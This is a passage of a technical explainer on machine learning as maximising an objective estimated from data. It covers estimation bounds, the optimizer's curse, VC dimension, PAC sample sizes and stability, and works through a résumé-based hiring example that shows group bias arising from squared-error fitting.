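# Machine learning as maximising an objective that can only be estimated from data

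## The formulation and its parts

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by fitting a rule to examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. Spam filters, chatbots and programs that set insulin doses are very different products, but the mathematical problem behind them is nearly always to find the best rule in a set of possible rules, according to some measure of how good each one is. Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because it depends on all the cases the rule might ever meet and the developer has only a sample of them. The computer instead scores rules on the sample and returns one that scores well. Mathematicians have worked since the 1960s on what this score alone can guarantee about the rule's later behaviour.

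A compact statement of the problem comes from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, which appeared in *Science* in 2019. Find

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ,

where the algorithm has the value of f(θ) for no θ whatever and can only reason about it from data. They call this the standard approach, and they state it in order to argue with it (they would rather put constraints on the algorithm), but as a description of what most of the field does it is hard to fault.

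The symbol θ stands for one solution the computer could return. For a straight line, θ is a slope and an intercept, while for a neural network it is the weights, which may number in the billions. The feasible set Θ contains every solution the computer is allowed to return. The true objective f assigns each solution a real number, with larger being better, and is usually an average over some unknown probability distribution. "Arg max" means the set of solutions at which f is highest. There can be several, so the formula uses "∈" instead of "=".

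The data form a sample D of m examples, which the theory treats as random draws from the unknown distribution. The computer can use D to calculate an estimated objective, f̂(θ), for any θ. A solution with the highest estimate is a sample maximiser. A learning algorithm a is any rule that takes a sample and returns a solution, a(D), which need not be a sample maximiser. Since D is random, a(D) is also random, so running the same algorithm on a fresh sample can give a different solution. When a theorem in this subject holds "with probability 95%", the probability is nearly always over the draw of the sample.

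Much of the literature describes the problem as minimising a loss L(θ), a number that measures how bad a solution is. This is equivalent to maximising f = −L, because any θ that makes L(θ) smallest also makes −L(θ) largest. An "empirical risk minimiser", a common term in statistics, is therefore a sample maximiser.

### Four kinds of learning in the same notation

Regression means predicting a number Y from an input X. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, use it as their first illustration. Here Θ is a set of functions, each of which turns an input into a prediction. The true objective is the negative mean squared error,

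f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²],

where E is the average over the whole distribution of inputs and outcomes. The estimate replaces that average with one over the sample:

f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Anyone with the data can compute f̂ in a moment. Computing f would take the distribution itself.

In classification the output is a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Θ is a set of classifiers, f(θ) is the probability that θ labels a new example correctly, and f̂(θ) is the fraction of the sample that it labels correctly. Vapnik's *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) treats classification and regression as one problem with two different losses. In classification the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the probability of error. In regression the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

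Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word in a text. Θ is the set of all settings of the network's weights. Given some text, each setting θ assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every word or fragment of a word). The true objective f(θ) is the average logarithm of the probability that θ gives to the actual next word, over all the text the developer has in mind, and f̂(θ) is the same average over the training text. Maximising f̂(θ) is maximum likelihood estimation, which Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) lists alongside least squares as a case of the general scheme. Next-word prediction fits the scheme a little loosely, because successive words in a document are not independent draws, so it is better to treat whole documents as the examples, and because it isn't obvious what distribution "all the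 text" refers to.

Reinforcement learning covers tasks that take a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situation in which the next one is made. A solution is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and Θ is a set of policies. A reward function scores what happens along the way. The true objective is the expected return, typically the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less. One can compute f̂ by running a policy many times and averaging the returns, but often the only records come from another policy that was already in use. Thomas and colleagues used a simulated diabetes task in which the policy sets the insulin dose before a meal. The standard algorithm they ran for comparison computed f̂ from such records by importance sampling, which reweights each recorded history by how much more or less likely it would have been under the new policy. Some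 algorithms, such as Q-learning, never compute f̂ and instead maximise f indirectly by optimising a related function.

Reinforcement learning also fits the formulation less well than the other tasks do, because the distribution behind f(θ) depends on θ. Changing a policy changes the situations it encounters, whereas a photograph of a cat is the same whichever classifier training produces.

### Where the framing came from

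The mathematics goes back to a three-page paper that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in Moscow in 1968. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) describes it as the true beginning of statistical learning theory. The 1968 paper's introduction already gave the construction of learning algorithms as its motivation. The full version, *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), starts from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the relative frequency of an event in repeated trials approaches its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis point out that many applications require judging the probabilities of a whole class of events from the same sample, which takes more than Bernoulli's theorem. To apply this to machine learning, let each event be "classifier θ makes a mistake". The relative frequency is then θ's error rate on the sample, and the probability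 is its true error rate.

In 1991 Vapnik complained that the field had plenty of algorithms but no clear understanding of the mathematical problem they were supposed to solve. His formulation is the one above with the sign reversed. The learner seeks, from a given set of functions, the one with the smallest expected loss under a fixed but unknown distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, the expected loss cannot be computed, so the learner minimises the average loss on the sample instead. Vapnik then asked whether the expected loss of the chosen function approaches the lowest in the set as data accumulate, and how fast.

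Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached the problem from computer science and added a limit on running time. In this definition, a class of programs is learnable if some algorithm, for every program in the class and every distribution of examples, finds a close approximation to that program with high probability, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision demanded. The definition allows two kinds of failure, which are easy to confuse. The learned program may be wrong on a small fraction of cases, and there is a small chance that an unrepresentative sample makes it much worse than that. Valiant used one parameter, h, for both (an error of at most 1/h, with probability at least 1 − 1/h) and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later writers mostly use two, usually with δ for the chance of an unrepresentative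 sample.

Valiant's definition also assumes that the class contains the right answer, whereas Vapnik's requires only the best approximation in the class. Vapnik's is closer to what people do when they fit a model to real data.

### Four gaps

A solution can disappoint for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

The approximation gap is the distance between the best solution in Θ and the best conceivable one. If the true relationship is a curve and Θ contains only straight lines, even the best line won't fit exactly. More data won't reduce the gap, though a larger Θ might.

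The estimation gap is the difference between f̂(θ) and f(θ) for a given solution θ. It exists because the sample is finite, and for any one solution chosen before the sample is drawn, it shrinks as the sample grows.

The optimisation gap is the difference between the solution the computer returns and the sample maximiser. It is zero when fitting a straight line with squared error, because a formula gives the answer. A neural network has no such formula, so training moves the weights step by step towards higher f̂ and often stops because the budget has run out.

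The specification gap is the difference between f and what people want. Somebody chose f, perhaps because it was easy to compute, and it may leave out something that matters.

In a set of slides on large-scale learning, Bottou writes the total shortfall as a sum. Let θ° be the best conceivable solution, θ* the best in Θ, and θ̂ the sample maximiser. Then

f(θ°) − f(a(D)) = [f(θ°) − f(θ*)] + [f(θ*) − f(θ̂)] + [f(θ̂) − f(a(D))].

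The first bracket is the approximation gap and the last is the optimisation gap, measured on the true objective. The middle bracket is the shortfall caused by the estimation gap. If f̂ agreed with f everywhere, θ̂ would be as good as θ* and this bracket would be zero. The last bracket can be negative because a sample maximiser need not maximise the true objective, so an algorithm that stops short of it may return parameters with a higher true objective.

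How to divide one's effort among the three depends on whether examples or computing time is the limit. When examples are the limit, Bottou advises using all of them, optimising fully and adjusting the size of Θ. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, analyses the case where computing time is the limit. The time spent on optimisation then becomes part of the tradeoff, and optimising less accurately becomes one of the options.

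The sum does not include the specification gap. All three brackets are measured in units of f, so even if they were all zero, the result could still be something nobody wanted.

### What a sample can establish about one solution

For a single solution, the estimation gap is under good control. Suppose the score on each example lies between 0 and 1 (1 for a correct label, say, and 0 for a wrong one), the m examples are independent draws, and someone settles on θ before seeing any of them. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 then gives

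Pr(|f̂(θ) − f(θ)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives √(ln 40 / 2000), or about 0.043. A classifier that gets 90% of the sample right therefore has a true accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3%, unless the sample was one of the unlucky 5%.

This result assumes nothing about the distribution or θ, so a line with two parameters and a network with billions of weights get the same ±0.043. Halving the margin takes four times the data, and getting to ±0.01 takes around 18,400 examples. Raising the confidence takes comparatively little extra data. Going from 95% to 99.9% on the same 1,000 examples only widens the margin to about ±0.062.

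But Hoeffding's inequality requires θ to be fixed in advance, and a learning algorithm chooses θ using the data. The class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, one of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's examples, shows how large the resulting error can be. If we draw 1,000 points at random from the interval and put an open interval one millionth long around each, the union of these small intervals contains every point in the sample, so its relative frequency is 1. Its total length is at most a thousandth, so the probability that a new point falls inside it is at most 0.001. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this set, as if it had been chosen before the sample was drawn, would give a probability of at least 0.957.

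Real feasible sets are usually more restricted than that, but choosing the solution with the highest estimate still favours solutions whose estimates happen to be too high. The inequality does hold for held-out data, because those examples played no part in choosing θ, so θ can be treated as fixed.

### A worked example: predicting aptitude from résumés

Thomas and colleagues built an artificial hiring problem in which the distribution is known exactly, unlike in real life, so each gap can be calculated.

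Applicants belong to group A or group B with equal probability. An applicant's aptitude, Y, follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1 in group A and on −1 in group B. The quality of the résumé, X, is aptitude plus independent noise with variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X with a straight line, without access to the group. The objective is negative mean squared error.

The best line is 2x/3. Over all applicants, Y has mean 0 and variance 2, with 1 coming from the spread inside each group and 1 from each group's centre lying 1 away from the overall mean. The noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to aptitude, so the variance of X is 3 and the covariance of X and Y is the variance of Y, which is 2. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of X, or 2/3, and the line passes through the origin because both means are zero.

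In group A the average résumé score is +1, so the line predicts an average aptitude of 2/3, a third of a point below the true average of 1. In group B the signs are reversed, and the line overestimates aptitude by a third of a point on average. The difference between the mean errors, A minus B, is −2/3, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. Thomas and colleagues treat a difference of this kind as discrimination, while acknowledging that this is one definition among many.

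They also claim that 2x/3 beats every possible predictor, not only every line. This is a harmless mistake, which arises because their derivation treats aptitude as a single normal distribution when it is a mixture of two. The best predictor is the slightly curved function x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Its mean squared error is about 0.6625, against 0.6667 for the line, and its difference between the groups is about −0.65, so using a straight line causes very little of the problem.

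The approximation gap is about 0.004. The optimisation gap is zero, because least squares has an exact solution. Estimating the slope and intercept from a sample of 1,000 applicants adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error. By the standards of the formulation this is an excellent result, even though the model underrates one group and overrates the other by a third of a point each.

The difference between the groups also appears reliably. Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 separate training sets of 1,000 applicants, fitted a line to each and calculated the true difference between the groups, which averaged −0.67. With an infinite sample, the fitted line would be exactly 2x/3 and the difference would remain, so better estimation cannot remove it. They also rule out other common causes, since the groups are the same size, the recorded aptitudes are accurate, and the algorithm is not given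 a new applicant's group.

The remaining part is the objective. When résumés are noisy, minimising squared error means pulling every prediction towards the overall average, which overestimates people below the average and underestimates people above it. Group B has more people below the average. For a line with slope s, the difference between the groups' mean errors is 2s − 2, which is zero only when s = 1. The best line with that slope is y = x, and its mean squared error is 1.0, 50% higher than that of the least-squares line. An algorithm that maximises f will never return y = x, and more data only makes that more certain.

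One could instead change Θ to let the predictor use the applicant's group. The best predictions are then x/2 + ½ for group A and x/2 − ½ for group B. The mean error is zero in both groups, and the mean squared error falls to 0.5, lower than is possible without using the group. Thomas and colleagues note that this needs enough data on each group, and that new applicants' résumés may not reveal their group. Two applicants with identical résumés would also get predictions one point apart solely because they belong to different groups, and many people would call that discrimination too.

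## Proofs that the best-scoring solution can be nearly the best

A sample maximiser has the highest estimate in the feasible set, usually partly through luck. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when analysts estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate, that investment will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased. Choosing a classifier by its score on a sample has the same structure, so any proof that the sample maximiser is a good choice has to allow for this effect.

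### Why the winner looks too good

Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate for an option chosen in advance averages zero, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Each option's estimate is still unbiased, but choosing the highest estimate means choosing the option with the highest error.

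More options make this worse, though each extra option adds less. The average is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. It reaches 2 with about thirty options, according to a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The general proof is one line. With θ̂ for the sample maximiser and θ* for the best solution in Θ,

f̂(θ̂) − f(θ̂) ≥ f̂(θ̂) − f(θ*) ≥ f̂(θ*) − f(θ*).

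The left inequality holds because θ* is at least as good as θ̂ on the true objective, and the right one holds because θ̂ has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because θ* does not depend on the sample. The estimation gap of θ̂ therefore averages zero or more.

The bias shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. If those values are −1, 0 and 1, the winner's estimated value is too high by 0.54 on average, and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. If they are spaced 3 apart, the bias is 0.07 and the winner is the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), because a simulation error had made the originally published biases too small (0.22 and 0.00).

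Correlation between the estimates also reduces the upward bias in the winner's score. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, which makes the winner look too good. If the errors always agree, the winner's score is too high only 50% of the time and too low just as often, so the bias vanishes. Classifiers scored on the same sample usually fall between these two cases, because an example that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others.

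Suppose ten classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, are tested on 1,000 examples. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so if their errors are independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 91.5%. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that, for models sharing one validation set, this upward bias is largest when the models are equally good. With normally distributed scores, it falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of validation examples.

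### Correcting the estimates, and what the correction costs

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior opinion, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values vary from option to option, following a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ. An option with estimate V then has an expected true value of

μ₀ + (V − μ₀) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

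Every estimate moves towards μ₀, and it moves further when the errors are large compared with the real differences. In the example with three worthless options, τ is zero, so all three estimates shrink to exactly zero, their true value. The corrected values are free of the curse because they are right on average given any particular set of estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates.

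The correction requires μ₀, τ, σ and the shape of the distributions, and Ben-Haim asks in his notes where these should come from. If every option has the same prior and the same σ, these assumptions affect only the forecast, because the correction doesn't change the ranking. When some estimates are noisier than others, the assumptions can also change which option is chosen.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which has a variance of 66.5. The highest of these labels is 60, so choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the correctly labelled one.

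The formula can pick the right box. The nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of about 71.5. Subtracting the variance of the dice leaves about 5 for τ², and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the exact box. But someone who guessed that the contents vary with a standard deviation of 5 coins would have shrunk the 60 only to 51.7 and picked the wrong box. The first calculation estimates the prior from the options themselves, which works better with many options than with nine. It is a rough version of hierarchical Bayes, one of two remedies that Gelman (2026) describes in the post *The optimizer's curse*.

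### Adding up failure probabilities

Gelman also points out that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If three options are all worth zero, for example, any choice is as good as another. Learning theorists mostly study the decision. They try to bound how far f(θ̂) can fall below f(θ*), without using a prior.

When Θ contains a finite number K of solutions, Hoeffding's inequality is nearly all one needs. The chance that at least one of K estimates is off by t or more cannot exceed the sum of the K separate chances, which is at most 2K exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to the failure probability δ and solving for t gives

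t = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all solutions in the feasible set are simultaneously within t of their true values. This is called uniform convergence, and it means the bound applies to whichever solution the algorithm returns. For a million solutions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.03.

The guarantee for the sample maximiser follows from going down by t, across, and down by t again:

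f(θ̂) ≥ f̂(θ̂) − t ≥ f̂(θ*) − t ≥ f(θ*) − 2t.

So the best-scoring solution is within about 0.06 of the best of the million. This bound can be tightened to about 0.043, because θ* does not depend on the sample and its estimate needs only the narrow margin for a single solution.

Because K appears inside a logarithm, t grows slowly as the feasible set gets larger. Raising K from a million to a trillion widens t only from 0.030 to 0.040. Getting every estimate within 0.01 takes about 87,500 examples for a million solutions, less than five times as many as for one.

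Adding up the probabilities loosens the bound very little when the solutions are unrelated. If a million classifiers guess labels by independent coin flips, all have a true accuracy of 50%, and on 10,000 examples the luckiest would score about 52.4% on average. Its gap of 0.024 is not far below the bound of 0.03. The sum loosens the bound more when solutions resemble each other, because two nearly identical classifiers have misleading scores on nearly the same samples, and the sum counts those samples twice.

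K also has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. A developer who looks at the sample, thinks of a new family of rules and tries ten of those rules has to count every rule the data could have led them to try, and that number is usually impossible to work out.

### Infinite feasible sets and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many straight lines, so the formula above gives t = ∞ for them. But a computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it can represent only finitely many lines. If the slope and intercept take 32 bits each, there are at most 2⁶⁴ lines, and with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence t is about 0.05. This works for small models, but with a billion weights of 32 bits each, getting t down to 0.1 would take over a trillion examples. Useful bounds for large networks therefore need a different argument.

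Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the solutions can label a sample of m points. Two classifiers that give every point the same label count as one. For example, a threshold classifier labels a number 1 if it is at least c and 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many values of c, but on m distinct points they produce only m + 1 different labellings, one for each place where the labels can switch from 0 to 1.

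The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how rich a set of classifiers is in this sense. Θ *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to the points, some classifier in Θ produces that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that Θ shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, since c can lie on either side of it. They can't shatter two points, because no threshold labels the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which label everything inside them 1, have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain either, both or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3.

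A class with VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways when m is at least d, where e is about 2.718. This limit is a polynomial in m, whereas there are 2^m conceivable labellings. The logarithm of a polynomial grows very slowly, so something like the bound for finite classes still works.

It takes one more idea, because the true objective involves all possible inputs and not only those in the sample. The 1971 proof imagines a second sample of the same size. If some classifier's score on the real sample is far from its true accuracy, it is probably also far from its score on the second sample, so it is enough to compare the two scores, and that involves only 2m points. With N(2m) for the largest number of labellings on 2m points, the result is

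Pr(some θ in Θ has |f̂(θ) − f(θ)| > t) ≤ 4 N(2m) exp(−mt²/8).

For thresholds with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives t of about 0.11. That is more than three times the figure for a million unrelated classifiers, which is far too large for such a simple family. The 8 in the exponent causes this by making the bound much looser than Hoeffding's. Later proofs have better constants and remove the logarithm of m, so t is of order √(d/m).

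The open sets of the previous section can give any labels to any finite number of points, so their VC dimension is infinite and no bound of this kind applies. Sridharan (2012) explains in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* that, for classification with no restriction on the distribution, uniform convergence and learnability each hold exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

### How many examples it takes

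Guarantees of the kind Valiant introduced are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Here ε is the most by which the returned classifier's error rate may exceed the lowest in Θ. The number of examples needed depends heavily on whether Θ contains a perfect classifier. If it does (the "realizable" case, which was Valiant's), the best methods need on the order of (d + log 1/δ)/ε examples. If it may not (the "agnostic" case), they need on the order of (d + log 1/δ)/ε².

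The finite case shows where the extra factor of 1/ε comes from. Suppose a perfect classifier exists and the algorithm returns any classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample. A classifier with a true error rate above ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below exp(−εm). Summing this bound over K classifiers shows that ln(K/δ)/ε examples are enough. For a million classifiers, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,700 examples. Without a perfect classifier, the earlier bound of 2t requires about 350,000.

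If some candidate classifier makes no errors, a single mistake is enough to rule out another. Otherwise, the algorithm has to distinguish, for example, a classifier with a 20% error rate from one with 21%, and measured error rates vary much more by chance near 20% than near zero.

In a middle case, the input fully determines the label, but by a rule outside Θ. For example, a detailed enough medical scan might settle whether a patient has some abnormality, by a rule that no classifier in Θ reproduces. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sample size growing as 1/ε, rather than 1/ε², is then sometimes enough. The bound depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. For a fixed VC dimension, and ignoring logarithms, the sample size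 grows as the cube root of the diameter, divided by ε, where the previous bound had the diameter itself. The algorithm combines a sample maximiser with memorisation of the labels it has seen. But two thresholds on a line disagree on infinitely many inputs, as do two straight lines in a plane, and when the diameter is infinite the required sample size can again grow as 1/ε².

### When another method beats the sample maximiser

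Uniform convergence shows that maximising the estimate works, but leaves open whether another way of using the same data would work better. Two papers from the summer of 2026 nearly answer that question for classification.

When a perfect classifier exists, the sample maximiser is not always optimal. Its expected error is at most of order d log(m/d)/m, and on some problems it is that large, whereas the best possible error is of order d/m. This is because many classifiers may fit the sample perfectly, and the algorithm may return a bad one.

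A construction in *Relatively Smart* (2026) takes this to the extreme. Scaled down, it looks like this. There are 1,000 possible inputs, all equally likely, and Θ contains every labelling in which one of the two labels appears at most 100 times. The true label is always 0, and the sample has 50 examples. A classifier that says 0 on those 50 inputs and on 50 others, and 1 on the remaining 900, belongs to Θ and fits the sample perfectly. Its true error rate is 90%. Simply predicting the commonest label in the sample gives no errors at all. (The VC dimension here is at least 100, so a sample of 50 is too small for the general bounds to promise anything.)

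The simplest known remedy is to split the sample into thirds, find a classifier that fits each third perfectly, and take a majority vote of the three on every new input. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that this has an error of order (d + log 1/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. Steve Hanneke found the first method with this guarantee a decade earlier, but it was much more complicated.

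The vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three classifiers are, so its error rate is at most the sum, over the three pairs, of the fraction of inputs that both classifiers get wrong. If each classifier were wrong on 3% of inputs, independently of the others, each pair would be wrong together on about 0.09%, and the vote would be wrong on less than 0.3%. But some inputs may be hard for any classifier trained on a third of the sample, so the classifiers may make the same mistakes even though their training data is separate. Most of the proof shows that these shared mistakes are rare enough even in the worst case.

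Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, cover the case where Θ may contain no perfect classifier. With L* for the lowest error rate in Θ, their method returns a classifier with an error rate of at most

L* + C · [ √( L*(d + log 1/δ)/m ) + (d + log 1/δ)/m ],

where C is a constant. Nobody can improve on this except in the constant, because a matching lower bound goes back to the 1990s. When L* is zero, only the second term is left and the formula gives the rate for a perfect classifier. When L* is, say, 20%, the square root dominates.

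The method scores each input by averaging rules trained on longer and longer stretches of the data, then uses fresh examples to choose a cut-off for the score. Choosing the cut-off also means maximising over a sample, but the set of cut-offs is so simple that there is little room to overfit. Neither the final classifier nor the vote needs to belong to Θ.

Leaving out constants and δ, the comparison is as follows.

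| Lowest error rate in Θ | Best possible excess error | Sample maximiser, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | d/m | (d/m) · log(m/d) |
| Small, L* | √(L*d/m) + d/m | √(L*d/m) · √log(1/L*) + (d/m) · log(m/d) |
| Well above zero | √(d/m) | √(d/m) |

So maximising the estimate is optimal, up to a constant factor, whenever even the best available classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. This is true of most real problems, if only because people mislabel things. In other cases, the method is worse than optimal by at most a logarithmic factor, log(m/d), which is about 11.5 for d = 10 and a million examples.

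These results are about rates, and their constants are too large to give useful numerical bounds at ordinary sample sizes. The constant in the theorem of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy is 10 million, so for d = 10 and 95% confidence the bound is uninformative until the sample passes 130 million. Mathiasen and colleagues have a constant of 700 million, which raises the figure to at least nine billion. The methods may do much better than these bounds guarantee, but the theorems don't justify taking a vote instead of maximising the estimate for a practitioner with 10,000 examples.

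### Learning when the sample maximiser fails

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) shows that in problems more general than classification, the sample maximiser can do worse than lose a logarithm. It can fail altogether while another algorithm succeeds. Vapnik already knew of a trivial case in which learning does not need uniform convergence. If one solution beats all the others on every possible example, the sample maximiser will always find it, however inaccurate the estimates for the others are. The 2010 paper's examples are not trivial in this way.

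Sridharan, who co-wrote that paper, sets out the main one in detail. The task is to guess the centre of a cloud of points in a space with many coordinates, when some coordinates of each point are missing. The guess must lie within distance 1 of the origin. The loss on an example is the distance from the guess to the point, counting only the coordinates that are present. Suppose every point lies at the origin, and each coordinate goes missing independently with probability ½. The best guess is then the origin, with a loss of zero.

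If there are more than 2^m coordinates, the chance that at least one is missing from all m examples is over 63%. A guess one unit out along a missing coordinate has zero loss on the whole sample, so it is a sample maximiser. On a new example the coordinate is present half the time, so the guess's true average loss is ½. For ten examples, this takes just over a thousand coordinates, and for thirty, about a billion.

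The origin also has zero loss on the sample, so a sensible algorithm might return it. To rule this out, Sridharan adds a very small term to the loss that pulls every coordinate towards 1. This makes the sample maximiser unique, and with infinitely many coordinates its true loss is, with probability 1, at least ½ for any sample size. The best solution has a loss of at most 0.01.

Yet the problem is easy to learn. Stochastic gradient descent starts at the origin, goes through the m examples once, takes a small step to reduce the loss on each, and returns the average of its positions. The expected loss of that average exceeds the lowest possible by at most an amount of order 1/√m, however many coordinates there are. Along a coordinate that is missing from the whole sample, only the added term moves the solution, and its gradient is too small for one pass of small steps to move it far.

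Regularisation also works. Here it means minimising the average loss on the sample plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the distance of the guess from the origin. With λ of order 1/√m, the result is again within order 1/√m of the best. A common explanation of such penalties, that they keep Θ small, fails here because uniform convergence would not hold even if the guess had to lie within a tiny distance of the origin. No fixed limit on the distance would suit every distribution either, since the centre of another cloud might lie a full unit away.

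Both methods are stable, meaning that replacing one example in the sample hardly changes the resulting solution's loss on any given example. To see why this limits the estimation gap, suppose we replace one example with a fresh one and run the algorithm again. The new solution wasn't trained on the removed example, so the difference between the old and new solutions' losses on it measures how much the old one benefited from training on it. Averaged over all the examples and over random samples, this difference is exactly the expected estimation gap. Stability keeps the difference small, so it limits the expected gap whatever the size of Θ.

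The penalty makes the algorithm stable because it guarantees a minimum curvature in the function being minimised. Suppose that moving the guess by some distance changes the loss on an example by at most L times that distance. Replacing one of m examples then moves the minimiser by at most 2L/(λm), so the loss on any example changes by at most 2L²/(λm). A larger λ reduces this change but pulls the solution further from the minimiser of the average loss alone, adding an error proportional to λ. The two effects balance when λ is of order 1/√m.

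In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved that a problem in Vapnik's general setting is learnable if and only if some stable algorithm comes close to maximising the estimate f̂, with the shortfall vanishing as the sample grows. Any learnable problem can therefore be learned by nearly maximising f̂, even though maximising it exactly sometimes fails. Their general method for building such an algorithm works for every learnable problem but is usually far too slow to run.

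The example with missing coordinates needs a number of coordinates that grows exponentially with the sample, but Vitaly Feldman showed in 2016 that far fewer are enough. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) recount in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that, for convex problems of this type, the excess loss of a sample maximiser can be of order d/m, where d is now the number of coordinates. Gradient descent achieves 1/√m regardless of d. With a million coordinates and 10,000 examples, the first rate is 100, too large to give a useful guarantee, and the second is 0.01. These are worst cases, and the sample maximiser does fine on many problems with a million parameters.

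### What the proofs assume

All of these guarantees rest on independent draws, bounded scores and a distribution that stays the same when the solution goes into use.

When examples are not independent, a data set often holds less data than its size suggests. If a data set of 10,000 rows contains every example ten times, it holds only 1,000 independent draws, and t for a million solutions is 0.094 instead of 0.03. Subtler failures of independence can hurt some methods much more than others. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary who sees an independent sample and adds more examples, all correctly labelled. These additions can harm a classical method that is optimal on average for independent draws, because the proof of its optimality assumes that every example was equally likely to be the new one to be predicted. By adding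 as many examples as there were originally, the adversary can raise the method's expected error to 25% on a class of VC dimension 1. A handful of added examples is enough to remove the advantage of the voting methods.

The sample maximiser keeps its guarantee of order d log(m/d)/m, where m counts only the original examples, however many the adversary adds. A perfect classifier exists in this setting and the added labels are correct, so the algorithm still returns a classifier that makes no mistakes on the whole data set. That classifier therefore makes no mistakes on the original sample, where uniform convergence applies as before. Developers who select training data by looking at what they already have create a similar dependence between examples, which is a decent argument for using this cruder method.

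Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded scores, and its guarantee is weak when losses are rare but very large. Suppose a policy loses 10 million dollars in one case in a million and nothing otherwise. Its true average loss is 10 dollars, but 99% of samples of 10,000 cases will contain no loss. Hoeffding's inequality still applies if one rescales the losses to lie between 0 and 1, but a margin of 0.03 then means 300,000 dollars. The squared error in the hiring example has no upper limit, because a normal distribution has none, so bounds for such cases need another assumption about how rare extreme values are.

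The last assumption is the hardest to check, because the training sample contains no information about how far the distribution will shift. The objective f is an average over the distribution that produced the sample, so if a developer trains a model on last year's applicants and uses it on next year's, the theorems still hold, but for last year's distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, the true value of any solution changes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A shift of 0.05 could therefore cancel most of the guarantee that 10,000 examples provide for a million solutions.

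## Proofs of what no learner can guarantee

The guarantees in the previous section all needed restrictions, such as a feasible set of limited richness or scores with a known range. Mathematicians have proved that some of these restrictions are necessary, so no algorithm could provide the guarantees without them. The proofs are mostly short, but they make assumptions of their own, some much less realistic than others.

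### No free lunch

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough for a full proof. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty.

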